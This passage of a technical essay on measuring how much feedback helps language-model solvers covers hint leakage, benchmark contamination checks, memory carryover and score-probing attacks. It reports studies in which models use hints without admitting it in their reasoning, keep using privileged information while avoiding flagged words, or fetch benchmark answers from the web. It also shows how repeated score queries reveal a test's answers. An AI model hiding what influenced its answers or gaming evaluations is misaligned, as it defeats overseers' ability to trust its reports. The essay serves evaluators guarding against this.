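Hou and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require defining a leak. One model saw only the four answer options and another saw the options and the hint, but neither saw the image. If the hint gives the answer away, the model that sees it should do better. The options-only model is needed as a baseline because a model may do better than chance from the options alone. Hou and colleagues conclude that the hints don't reveal the answers.

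The same comparison could automate the reader test for text problems. A model too weak to solve the problems on its own would act as the reader and try each one twice, once with the feedback and once without.

### Messages, episodes and recoveries

A leak rate can be low for messages and much higher for episodes, because one episode can contain many messages. With ten attempts, an episode can contain up to nine. If each message has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in nine messages is

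1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

At 0.3% per message, it is 2.7%.

These figures are for episodes that use all ten attempts. Most successful episodes end sooner and have fewer chances to leak. Leaks may also cluster on certain problems, which lowers the share of episodes affected. Labiad and colleagues report that 0.44% of hints were flagged and 3% of problems were affected. With about ten hints per problem, independent leaks would have affected about 4.3% of problems, so the leaks were somewhat clustered.

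The leak rate may also change during an episode. In the tutoring study, undefended tutors based on three general-purpose models first gave away the answer after 5 to 11 exchanges on average, depending on the model and the type of student. An audit of only the first message in each conversation would have missed most of these leaks.

The unit of a leak rate isn't always clear. Zhao and colleagues define their leak rate per conversation but describe the 4.58% for GPT-5 as a share of "responses". Their test set had 240 problems, and 11 out of 240 is 4.58%, so the figure is probably a share of conversations.

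For judging a gain, the most useful unit is the recovered item. In the running example, the solver failed 200 of 500 questions at first, then recovered 60, 30, 20 and 10 of them on attempts two to five. The feedback giver therefore wrote 200 + 140 + 110 + 90 = 540 messages. Suppose the judge flags 18 messages, each in a different episode that ended in success. The leak rate is then:

- 3.3% of messages (18 of 540);
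- 9% of episodes with feedback (18 of 200);
- 15% of recovered items (18 of 120).

The retry control recovered 70 items, so the net gain from feedback was only 50. The 18 flagged recoveries equal 36% of that gain. A study could truthfully report that fewer than 4% of messages leaked, even though leaks might explain more than a third of the effect of feedback.

### Rescoring

The simplest correction is to count the 18 flagged recoveries as failures. The solver then has 102 recoveries with feedback and 70 in the control, so the effect of feedback falls from 50 items (10 percentage points) to 32 (6.4 points).

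This correction removes only the leaks the judge found. If the judge catches 60% of leaks and raises no false alarms, the 18 flagged recoveries imply about 18/0.6 = 30 leaked ones. Counting all 30 as failures leaves 90 recoveries, and the effect of feedback is 20 items, or 4 points. The evaluator would first subtract any false alarms from the 18. With 6 false alarms, for example, the estimate would be 12/0.6 = 20 leaked recoveries, and the effect would be 30 items.

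The figure of 20 is a lower bound because it assumes that the solver would have failed every leaked item without the leak. The solver would probably have solved some of them anyway, since it also recovered 60 of the 120 items in the earlier breakdown in the control, without any comments. The correction removes the leaked items' successes from the run with feedback but not from the control.

A less severe correction is to give each leaked item its result from the control. If half of the 30 leaked items were also recovered in the control, the estimated effect of feedback rises from 20 items to 35. This may still be too low, because a message without the leak might also have helped the solver. The upper limit is the original 50, which would be correct if none of the leaks made a difference.

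The lower bound is only as reliable as the 60% estimate, which depends on how the judge defines a leak. A judge might catch 60% of the messages that state the answer but almost none of those that leave only the last step to do. In that case, counting both kinds as leaks would put the number of leaked recoveries above 30, and the effect of leak-free feedback could be less than 20 items.

Rescoring can also show whether a study's conclusions depend on leaks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility* removed credit when its detector had found the answer in the reasoning passed to the other model. The new rankings were similar to the originals, with an agreement of 0.81. The detected leaks therefore had only a limited effect on the rankings, although they could still have inflated all the models' scores.

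### Signs of copying in the solver's reasoning

An evaluator can also look for leaks in what the solver writes after it receives feedback. If the solver writes "the tutor says the answer is 520, so I'll use that", it has clearly copied the answer. But solvers don't always write down what influenced their answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mention the hints they use. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They then looked at cases where the hint led the model to switch to the suggested option. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. If solvers treat feedback the same way, most copying from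 it would go unmentioned in their reasoning.

Solvers may acknowledge feedback more often than hidden hints because they have been told to use it. But a solver that writes "following the feedback" may have worked through a correction or copied a result, so the acknowledgment doesn't help the evaluator much in finding leaks.

Keyword searches can also miss a model's use of leaked information. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained models with information that they wouldn't have later, and searched their messages for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged". The share of flagged traces rose during training, and a penalty for such words reduced it somewhat without affecting performance. But the search only measures how often models mention the information, and a model that has learned to avoid the words may still be using it. An evaluator therefore shouldn't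 treat a lack of visible copying as evidence that the solver worked out the answer.

A better sign of copying is an answer that doesn't follow from the steps before it. Suppose the solver of the sum-of-cubes problem still writes that xy is 32 and that 1000 − 960 is 40, but gives 520 as its final answer. The 520 must have come from outside the written solution, and the feedback is an obvious possible source.

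The evaluator can also change the message and run the attempt again. If the original feedback was "xy is 16, not 32", the evaluator could change the 16 to 15. A solver that just puts this number into its formula will answer 1000 − 450 = 550, while one that checks it against the problem will find the error and can still reach 520. This test uses only the final answer, so it works even if the solver shows no reasoning.

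## Items the model has met before the test

Even a perfect audit of the feedback can't detect an answer that the solver got from another source. The solver may have learned it during pretraining or later training, or it may find it on the web during the test.

Pretraining uses vast amounts of web text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points out that this text includes GitHub repositories where people keep benchmark problems alongside the official solutions. A developer can therefore contaminate a model without meaning to.

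Later training uses less text, but more of it resembles benchmark questions. Developers usually train the model to reproduce worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then have it attempt problems and reward correct final answers (reinforcement learning). In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated both stages with half of the questions from each of six benchmarks. When they added these questions to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with solutions by a stronger model, average accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% without them. Adding them to reinforcement learning made no clear difference (39.7% with them, 40.5% without). Worked solutions seem to be the greater danger, though the reinforcement learning was too short to show that contamination at that stage is harmless.

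### Answers on the web

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts that must be found by searching the web. It distinguishes external leakage, where the agent finds benchmark answers or solutions online, from internal leakage, where the model memorized them in training. External leakage is answer leakage in the sense used so far, and internal leakage is contamination.

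To find external leakage, they searched the agents' queries and page requests for benchmark-related terms. A judge model then checked whether the returned content closely matched the question. Their safeguards block sites known to host benchmarks, filter search queries and results, and restrict access to local files. The results, in percent, were:

| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, without → with safeguards | Overall accuracy, without → with safeguards |
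|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 → 46.5 | 63.4 → 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 → 62.2 | 68.6 → 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 → 75.4 | 70.2 → 69.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 → 76.2 | 64.2 → 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 → 51.9 | 71.3 → 70.8 |

Agents-A1 still solved nearly half of the affected questions after the safeguards blocked the leak. Counting every leaked success as a failure would have lowered its score by 10.3 points (91.6% of 11.2%), twice the actual drop of 5.1 points. Rerunning the affected items without the leak is therefore a better correction than rescoring, if the evaluator has the resources. In a feedback evaluation, the safeguards also have to cover the feedback giver if it can search the web.

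The safeguards don't prevent internal leakage. With no web or file access, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions, while open-weight models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.5's broad knowledge. The 28% therefore isn't a contamination rate, since a model can know a fact without having seen the question.

A model that starts with a few candidate answers may use search only to check them. If it gets a verdict after each attempt, it wouldn't need to search, because it could submit the candidates one after another.

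### Hints that bring back a memorized answer

The items that distort the gain from feedback are ones the solver has memorized but doesn't always recall. If it recalls an answer reliably, it gets the item right on the first attempt, so the item never reaches the feedback loop.

A model's recall of a test question can depend on how the evaluator presents it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that two Qwen2.5 base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when the questions came in the official chat format than when they came as plain text. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete many of these questions from memory, so its low score didn't mean that it had never met them. The chat format may have hurt its reasoning too.

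Retrieval can also depend on chance. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled two answers to a MATH-500 question they considered an obvious case of contamination, and got 4, which is correct, and 3.

A model can fail a memorized item at first and then appear to improve after a hint, because a feedback loop changes the prompt and draws a new sample. For example, a hint might name the theorem used in a well-known published solution. The hint could pass every leak audit, because a reader who had never seen the problem would still have nearly all the work to do. But a model that has memorized the solution might recall all of it from the theorem's name.

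A retry control accounts for answers that the solver would have recalled on any second try, but not for those recalled because of the hint's wording. The closest experiments concern training rather than hints, so it remains uncertain how often hints trigger recall.

### The familiarity test on PopQA

Jiang and colleagues tested the related idea that solvers might resist feedback about familiar topics. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions that comes with monthly Wikipedia page views for the two things each fact connects, such as a person and a birthplace. They treated page views as a measure of how often these things appeared in Llama 3.3's training data, and found no consistent relationship between page views and the model's accuracy over the rounds of feedback.

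This result doesn't settle whether contamination raises gains, because page views measure how popular a topic is, not whether the test item was in the training data. Thousands of pages may discuss a famous singer without containing the benchmark's question, and a question about an obscure village may be in the training data word for word.

PopQA questions ask for single facts, so a hint can't help the model recall a long solution. A null result on them is therefore weak evidence about competition mathematics, where a hint that names the right method could make a large difference.

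Familiarity might also make a wrong answer harder to give up and a correct one easier to recall, so an average over both effects could show little change. The questions that reach the feedback loop are also a biased sample, because those about popular topics are ones the model got wrong despite their popularity. The main test used only one model.

### Rewards that carry no information

The best-known warning about rising scores is a 2025 reinforcement learning study, in which Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models got better at mathematics when the training rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 when each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not it was right, and also when the rewards went to answers that matched a common wrong one. Llama 3.1-8B gained little or got worse.

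The paper concludes that the rewards helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. It tested this by generating arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have seen. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, because the new problems also differed in other ways. Their answers were often long decimals, and the correct reward was a score from 0 to 1 for closeness to the answer instead of a mark of right or wrong. Much of the gain on MATH-500 also came from adapting to the chat format, since training mostly brought the model back to the score it already had with plain text.

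Yan and colleagues found that as Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the reference answers to MATH-500 became more probable, while the full text of question and answer became less probable. Llama and OLMo, an open model family, did not show this pattern. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's scores on contaminated benchmarks by scaling the activity of particular neurons.

On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen improved only slightly. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to format its answers better. The study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but some uncontaminated questions would fit that description too.

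*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on clipping, a rule that limits how far one training update can change the model. It argues that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Its authors believe that their training data don't overlap with Qwen's. Even if they're right, the test questions could still have been in the model's pretraining data, so recall isn't ruled out.

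The two explanations may also be compatible. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives clipping a role in recall. Suppose clipping applies once a token's probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies and training keeps raising the token's probability. On a contaminated benchmark, the highly probable tokens tend to belong to the correct answer.

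Something similar can happen during a test. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts reward messages in the prompt as a model works on a question over several steps. With spurious messages, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than with real ones but still better than the ordinary baseline. The paper's explanation, which doesn't involve memory, is that on questions the model nearly always gets wrong, even a spurious message correctly marks its answer as wrong. So when a score rises after a supposedly uninformative signal, the evaluator still has to determine whether the cause is recall, formatting or feedback that happened to reveal whether the answer was right.

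### Checks for contamination

#### Text overlap

If the training data are public, an evaluator can search them for the test items. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, did this for the OLMo 2 models. They split each text into all its runs of 13 consecutive tokens and calculated

overlap = runs that occur anywhere in the training data / all runs in the text.

They treated a text as unseen if its overlap was below 20%. The texts they kept had an average overlap of 5.3%.

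Few developers publish their training data, and searching it for test items misses rewritten ones. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reviews evidence that paraphrases and translations of benchmark items can evade overlap checks and still inflate scores. The search can also flag text the model has not seen. None of Shi and colleagues' candidate texts from arXiv papers, mathematical proofs and code passed the filter, perhaps because such writing contains so many standard phrases.

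Evaluators who don't have the training data can look for signs in the model's probabilities that it trained on a test item, since models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on. Shi and colleagues tested 18 detectors of this kind. The best had an average AUC of 0.68, which means that, given one seen and one unseen text, it would rank the seen one higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

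#### Completing a truncated question

In the truncation test, a model has to complete a question from its opening words. The test needs only the model's output. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. Neither model completed any LiveMathBench questions. Qwen completed 20% of the 2024 AIME questions but none from 2025.

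The truncation test can miss contamination if the model learned a solution without memorizing the wording of the question. MinervaMath, another mathematics benchmark, may be an example. Yan and colleagues chose it as one of their two main contaminated benchmarks because Qwen's score rose so much under spurious rewards, but Qwen completed only 0.4% of its questions in the truncation test. Either the test missed the contamination or the rise had another cause.

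#### New items that match the old ones

An evaluator can compare a model's scores on the benchmark with its scores on new items of the same kind, instead of looking for signs that it memorized the benchmark. An early example is GSM1k (2024), a set of new grade-school math problems written to match GSM8K.

More recent sets often use programs to write the items. The generator in *Reasoning or Memorization?* produced 20 sets of 1,000 arithmetic problems, with 1 to 20 steps. Such items are easy to produce and certain to be new, but they test a narrower skill than MATH-500 does. People can write a set that stays closer to the original, but it is hard to prove that the two are equally difficult.

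#### Items dated after the training cutoff

A model can't have trained on a question about something that happened after its training data ended. Li and colleagues used this to study how models reason about the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict. They wrote 42 questions tied to 11 points in time and gave the models only information that was public at each point.

There is evidence that telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work, so testers have to rely on the dates of the test items. An item's date rules out earlier exposure only for models trained before the item appeared, and only if they can't search the web. Even new competition questions can resemble old ones. Sets of dated items are also often small, such as the 30 problems of one year's AIME.

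#### Simulated leakage

An evaluator can test a contamination check by deliberately contaminating a model and running the check on it. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, selected 600 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, trained it on 300 of them, and ran several checks on all 600. They did this with four models and two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag.

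Each check received an F1 score, which falls both when the check misses leaked items and when it flags clean ones. The most reliable check had the model write out the answer options and flagged a question if the model reproduced at least one. Its F1 was 82% to 88% on MMLU and 96% to 100% on HellaSwag. Another check kept only the last seven words of the question and tested whether the model still chose the right option. It scored 51% to 71%, which is poor, since flagging all 600 questions would score 67%.

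These figures probably overstate how well the checks work in practice. The models trained on the leaked questions ten times shortly before the test, while ordinary pretraining may include an item once among trillions of words. Hidayat and colleagues also tuned some of the checks on the same experiments.

Their design would suit a direct test of whether hints prompt recall. An evaluator could train a solver lightly on half of a set of questions it had failed, then keep the questions from both halves that it still fails. The solver would get the same kind of hints on both halves, with a control in which it retries without hints. If it recovered more of the trained questions than the untrained ones, and the gap was larger than in the control, the hints would be prompting recall.

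### How much a clean result proves

Statistical methods for detecting contamination often fail on real benchmarks. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran 335 evaluations of these methods, and 201 (60%) gave the correct result. One method raised false alarms when the suspect items and the comparison items differed in style or origin. Another needed more text than a benchmark contains.

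A result of "no evidence of contamination" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how much contamination the check could have found. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that should succeed 80% of the time, the smallest detectable share of contaminated items is about

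2.486 / (e × √m),

where m is the number of items and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to e = 0.66. For the 500 questions of the running example, the smallest detectable share of contaminated questions is then 17%, or 84 questions. That is more than the 50 questions the solver solved because of feedback, so the check could easily miss enough contamination to explain the whole effect. For the 30 problems of one AIME, the smallest detectable share is 69%.

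Shihab and colleagues found that the formula's sample sizes were unreliable in all nine settings that passed their validity checks, so these numbers are rough. They recommend simulating the exact test in advance.

### Checks after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes contamination harder to detect. After Wang and colleagues contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through fine-tuning, the best of ten detectors had an AUC of 0.89. Reinforcement learning on clean problems lowered this to 0.80. A simpler detector, based on the probability the model assigns to its own answers, fell from 0.75 to 0.61 and got close to chance with further training.

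The contaminated model kept an advantage of 5.0 points over a clean model that went through the same two stages (45.5% against 40.5%). Wang and colleagues report a remaining inflation of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning.

The paper attributes the loss of detectability to clipping. Many detectors rely on the model being more confident on items it has seen than on unseen ones, and training with clipping narrows that gap. With one algorithm, the simple detector's AUC fell to 0.58 with clipping but stayed at 0.74 without it.

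Contamination at the very end of training can be even harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with full chains of thought, the average score of one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. A check for verbatim recall had an AUC of 0.50 on that model, no better than guessing. The models had become more confident on similar questions they hadn't trained on, so high confidence no longer distinguished the questions they had seen.

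The usual detectors find little signal when benchmark items enter during reinforcement learning, because that stage rewards correct answers and doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and found that fine-tuning left a far stronger trace.

Two newer methods check whether the model's answers have become less varied. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each question and measures how similar the closest ones are. Answers to questions seen in reinforcement learning tend to be more alike.

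*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for contamination by showing the model its first answer, asking for a different solution, and comparing how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. On contaminated items, the second answer tends to follow the same reasoning as the first. The method raised the AUC by up to 30% over existing detectors, which performed close to chance.

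The method of Tao and colleagues already includes most of the steps of a feedback loop, so an evaluator with access to token probabilities could add it with little extra work. The evaluator would have to include items solved on the first attempt, because reinforcement learning reinforces paths that led to correct answers. The method also suggests that contamination can make a solver less responsive to feedback, not just quicker to recall an answer.

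### Older items, newer items and difficulty

In the running example, feedback raised the solver's score by 24 points on 500 questions. Suppose 300 of the questions appeared before the solver's training cutoff and 200 after it. The solver recovered 90 of the older ones, a gain of 30 points, and 30 of the newer ones, a gain of 15. Weighted by the number of questions, the two gains average (300 × 30 + 200 × 15)/500 = 24 points.

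It is tempting to blame contamination for the difference, but the gains alone can't show this. They fit at least two very different cases:

| | Older items: failed at first → recovered | Newer items: failed at first → recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 150 → 90 (60%) | 50 → 30 (60%) |
| Case B | 100 → 90 (90%) | 100 → 30 (30%) |

In case A, the solver recovered the same share of its failures on older and newer items. The gain was smaller on the newer items only because they were easier, so the solver had fewer failures to recover. In case B, it recovered three times as large a share of its failures on the older items. This could mean that the hints prompted recall, or that the difficulties in the newer questions are harder to explain in a hint.

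The evaluator can separate these explanations by running a second solver whose training ended before any of the 500 questions appeared. Suppose it gains 26 points on the older items and 15 on the newer ones. It can't have trained on either group, so its 11-point gap must come from differences between the questions themselves. Contamination could then explain only the remaining 4 points of the first solver's 15-point gap. The second solver's starting accuracy should also be similar to the first's.

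Even then, 500 questions may be too few. The 95% interval for the first solver's gap is about 8 to 22 points. If the two runs are independent, the uncertainty on the remaining 4 points is roughly ±10 points.

The feedback giver may also be contaminated. If it memorized the older questions, it has access to their reference answers even when the evaluator doesn't provide them, and its hints will be better on those questions. The second solver would benefit from these hints too, so the comparison would wrongly count their effect as a difference in difficulty. Using a feedback giver that is also too old to have been trained on the questions avoids this.

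Pang and colleagues list results on BrowseComp and on LiveBrowseComp, a newer benchmark of the same kind. GPT-5.2 scored 65.8% on BrowseComp and 28.0% on LiveBrowseComp, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.2% and 51.0%. If the newer questions were just harder, we would expect both models to drop by similar amounts. But the scores come from the original reports, which may have used different tools and settings, so the uneven drop is a reason to investigate and not yet evidence of contamination.

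### Feedback as future training data

An evaluation can also contaminate the next model. Many evaluators use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, so the provider receives every prompt. Balloccu and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers could expose benchmarks to closed models in this way.

Feedback evaluations can expose much more of a test set than ordinary tests, which send only the questions. Jiang and colleagues, for example, sent GPT-4.1 mini the reference answers and, for some benchmarks, the full solutions. If a provider trained a model on such conversations, the training data would include questions with worked solutions, which raised scores by almost nine points in Wang and colleagues' experiment. This would add little for public benchmarks such as the AIME, whose answers are already online, but it could make a private test set useless.

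Answers can still leak through the logs when the reference answer is withheld from the feedback giver. The loop stops when the solver is right, so any conversation that ends before the attempt limit ends with the correct answer. In the running example, the solver succeeded within four attempts on 410 of the 500 questions. Someone who had the logs and knew the stopping rule could therefore recover those 410 answers, even if the feedback consisted only of verdicts.

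A provider's terms determine whether it may train on test conversations, and these terms can differ between products and change over time. Evaluators should check the terms for the exact service they use, keep a dated copy of them, and turn off any optional data sharing. Running both the solver and the feedback giver on the evaluator's own machines is safer for private items, but it limits the test to models with open weights.

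## Feedback that carries over to other items, and held-out tests

Some systems keep feedback after the conversation about an item ends. An agent may write down a lesson after each scored item and read its notes before the next one, or a developer may rewrite the agent's prompt after seeing its score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such a system can adapt even if the model's weights never change, because tuned prompts and shared memory carry information forward.

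Held-out tests can check the fourth premise, that the improvement extends to items without feedback. They work only if the agent has received no information about the later items before being tested on them.

### Scoring each item before its feedback arrives

In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) turned existing benchmarks into streams of tasks. For each task, the agent searches its memory for similar past tasks and answers. It learns whether the answer was right only after answering, then stores the task, its answer and the result. The agent goes through the stream once, and every method gets the tasks in the same order.

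This order keeps the test sound because the agent's answer to item 300 can depend on the verdicts for items 1 to 299, but not on the verdict for item 300. The agent can therefore be tested on every item and then learn from it.

The best memory method, ReMem, helped a lot on some tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReMem succeeded on 92% of simulated household tasks in AlfWorld, compared with 50% for a simpler baseline called History. But on the 2025 AIME, ReMem solved 13% of the problems and History solved 23%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

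The order of the tasks also affects the score. A method that just retrieves similar past tasks had an average success rate of 57% when two of the streams ran from easy to hard, and 69% when they ran from hard to easy. An evaluator should therefore shuffle the stream several times and report the spread. A score can rise during the stream without any learning if the later items are easier, so the evaluator also has to run the same stream with the memory empty or frozen, as in the frozen-notes control described earlier.

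### How memory can leak

#### Counted retries

*Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called OMCE that keeps records of past tasks and more general guidance drawn from them. A small controller decides for each task whether to use the records, the guidance or neither. The agent gets up to four attempts per task and stops when it succeeds.

The study reports success on the first attempt separately from success within four attempts. It also includes Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects on a failed attempt before retrying but keeps nothing for the next task. With GPT-5.2 and one of the two versions of OMCE, the results in percent were:

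| Benchmark | First attempt, no memory | First attempt, OMCE | Within four, Reflexion | Within four, OMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 52.8 | 67.4 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| BBEH (reasoning puzzles) | 33.3 | 53.3 | 83.9 | 78.7 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 48.1 | 49.6 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.8 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 64.8 |

OMCE's memory raised first-attempt success on all four benchmarks, by 1.5 to 20 points. But within four attempts, Reflexion did better on three of the four, although it carried nothing over from other tasks. On MultiChallenge, Reflexion reached 98.2% through retries on the same item, compared with OMCE's 97.1%. Only the first-attempt score shows the effect of memory from earlier items, because retries can also raise later scores.

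Even that score depends partly on retries. OMCE stores every attempt, so by the time it reaches item 200 it may have had up to four verdicts on each of the previous 199. MemP, a competing method, got only one attempt per item, so it had less feedback to learn from. A fair comparison of memory methods would give each the same number of verdicts, or at least report how many each received.

The researchers also disclose a small overlap between tuning and testing. They chose OMCE's settings on 100 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and left those tasks in the scored stream. If the tuning gained 10 extra successes on those 100, it would raise the overall score by 0.9 points. That is small compared with the gains on the other benchmarks, but larger than the 0.2-point lead that the better version of OMCE has over MemP on BigCodeBench with GPT-5.2 (51.3% against 51.1%). Leaving the 100 tasks out of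 the score would have shown whether that lead depends on the overlap.

#### Repeated passes

If the agent goes through the stream twice, its memory already contains every item on the second pass. In the running example, the solver gets 300 of 500 questions right on the first pass and stores each of these questions with its answer and the word "correct". On the second pass, a search for similar questions finds the question itself. The solver can copy the 300 correct answers and avoid repeating the 200 wrong ones, so its second-pass score is an acc@2 with verdicts, even if it is reported as a first attempt.

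#### Near-duplicate items

Answers can leak even in a single pass if two items are nearly the same. When the agent answers a question correctly, the stored record is effectively the question with its reference answer. The agent can then reuse that answer on a reworded copy later in the stream, so the copy no longer tests whether the agent can work out the answer itself.

Items that share only a method are a harder case. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem's gains were larger on datasets with more similar tasks, with correlations of 0.717 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.563 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They take this as evidence that recurring structure helps an agent reuse its experience. With only about ten datasets, the lower correlation could be due to chance. Copied answers could also explain the pattern, since similar tasks make it easier to copy an answer as well as to reuse a method.

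The same question applies to OMCE's largest gain, which came on a BBEH stream that mixed 1,200 puzzles of six kinds, an average of 200 each. An agent that learns how to handle one kind can reuse the lesson many times, but its gain is little evidence of how it would do on other kinds. To check whether the agent learned methods or answers, an evaluator can compare its gains on items where the most similar earlier item had the same answer with its gains on items where that answer was different.

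Software tasks can overlap less obviously, because the code provided for one task may contain the answer to another. SWE-bench gives the agent a project's code as it stood before a particular fix. Two of the tasks Zhao, Shi and colleagues discuss come from Django, a web framework, and are numbered 13401 and 16560 in the order that programmers proposed the changes. If an agent works on 16560 first, the code it reads probably already contains the fix for 13401, and its notes could carry that fix into its attempt at 13401. Giving the agent each project's tasks in date order would prevent this.

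### Freezing the memory before the test

A stricter design separates learning from testing. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to an agent's harness, the software around the model that manages its prompts, tools and memory. The system tries different harnesses on labeled cases, records what failed and why, and then freezes these records. During the test, it may look up similar past cases and adjust the harness to the new case, but it gets no labels or feedback and can't continue its search for better harnesses.

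MemoHarness succeeded on 80.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 72.2% for Codex, the best of the fixed harnesses. The test cases gave no feedback, so retries and repeated passes can't explain the difference, but near-duplicates between the labeled cases and the test cases could. The two systems also differ in ways other than stored experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Testing on a different set of tasks shows how well what was learned from feedback carries over. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested this for methods that improve agents automatically, including GEPA, in which a model reads the records of failed runs and rewrites the agent's prompt. GEPA made strong gains on the first set of tasks, but when a second set was introduced, the gains carried over weakly or the changes even did harm, which testing on the first set alone would have missed.

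The designs compare as follows:

| Study | When the agent gets feedback | What the score on new items measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | after its only answer to each item | learning from earlier items in the stream |
| Zhao, Shi and colleagues | after each of up to four attempts | the same, with more feedback per earlier item |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues | on labeled cases before the test | transfer from labeled cases to the test |
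| *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* | while it is tuned on one set of tasks | transfer to a second set |

Testing on a stream suits an agent that will keep learning from feedback after deployment, while testing with a frozen memory suits a product that its maker tunes once before release.

### Recovering the answers from the score

Feedback can also carry over through the score itself, even if nobody comments on any item. Suppose a test has four yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator reports only the total score after each submission. A competitor who hasn't read the questions can proceed like this:

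| Submission | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 of 4 | |
| **no**, yes, yes, yes | 1 of 4 | the answer to question 1 is yes |
| yes, **no**, yes, yes | 3 of 4 | the answer to question 2 is no |
| yes, yes, **no**, yes | 3 of 4 | the answer to question 3 is no |
| yes, yes, yes, **no** | 1 of 4 | the answer to question 4 is yes |

Changing one answer moves the score up if the old answer was wrong and down if it was right. With n questions, one starting submission and n changes reveal every answer, for a total of n + 1. A 500-question test takes 501 submissions. (The last one isn't even needed, because the first score gives the number of questions whose answer is yes.)

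Rounding the score slows this down but doesn't stop it. If the evaluator reports whole percentages, changing one answer out of 500 usually doesn't change the reported score. But the competitor can first change answers until the score is just below a rounding threshold, where one more right answer raises the reported score.

A competitor can also inflate its score without learning any single answer for certain. Suppose it submits 100 sets of random answers to the 500 questions and reverses every set that scores below 50%. Each set is now slightly better than chance on this test. A majority vote of the 100 sets gets about 64% of the questions right, and a vote of 400 sets gets about 76%. Both votes would score 50% on new questions.

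An agent that keeps every change to its prompt that raises the benchmark score runs the same risk on a smaller scale. Some changes help in general, while others happen to suit these 500 questions, and the agent can't tell which are which from the score alone.

### Limiting what the score reveals

The standard advice is to use a test set once, but researchers reuse test sets for years. Two proposals from 2015 were meant to make reuse safe by revealing less about the test set each time.

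#### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analyst who works freely with a training set and checks the results on a holdout set. Each check can influence what the analyst tries next, so later ideas may no longer be independent of the holdout set.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. It compares a model's average score on the two sets. If the scores are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, which means that the model has overfitted the training set, the analyst receives the holdout score with some random noise added. (The paper's introduction says that the noise is added to the training score. This seems to be a slip, since the analyst already knows that score.)

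The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence a published result. If no single test item noticeably affects the reply, the analyst can't learn any item's label from it. The number of checks the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

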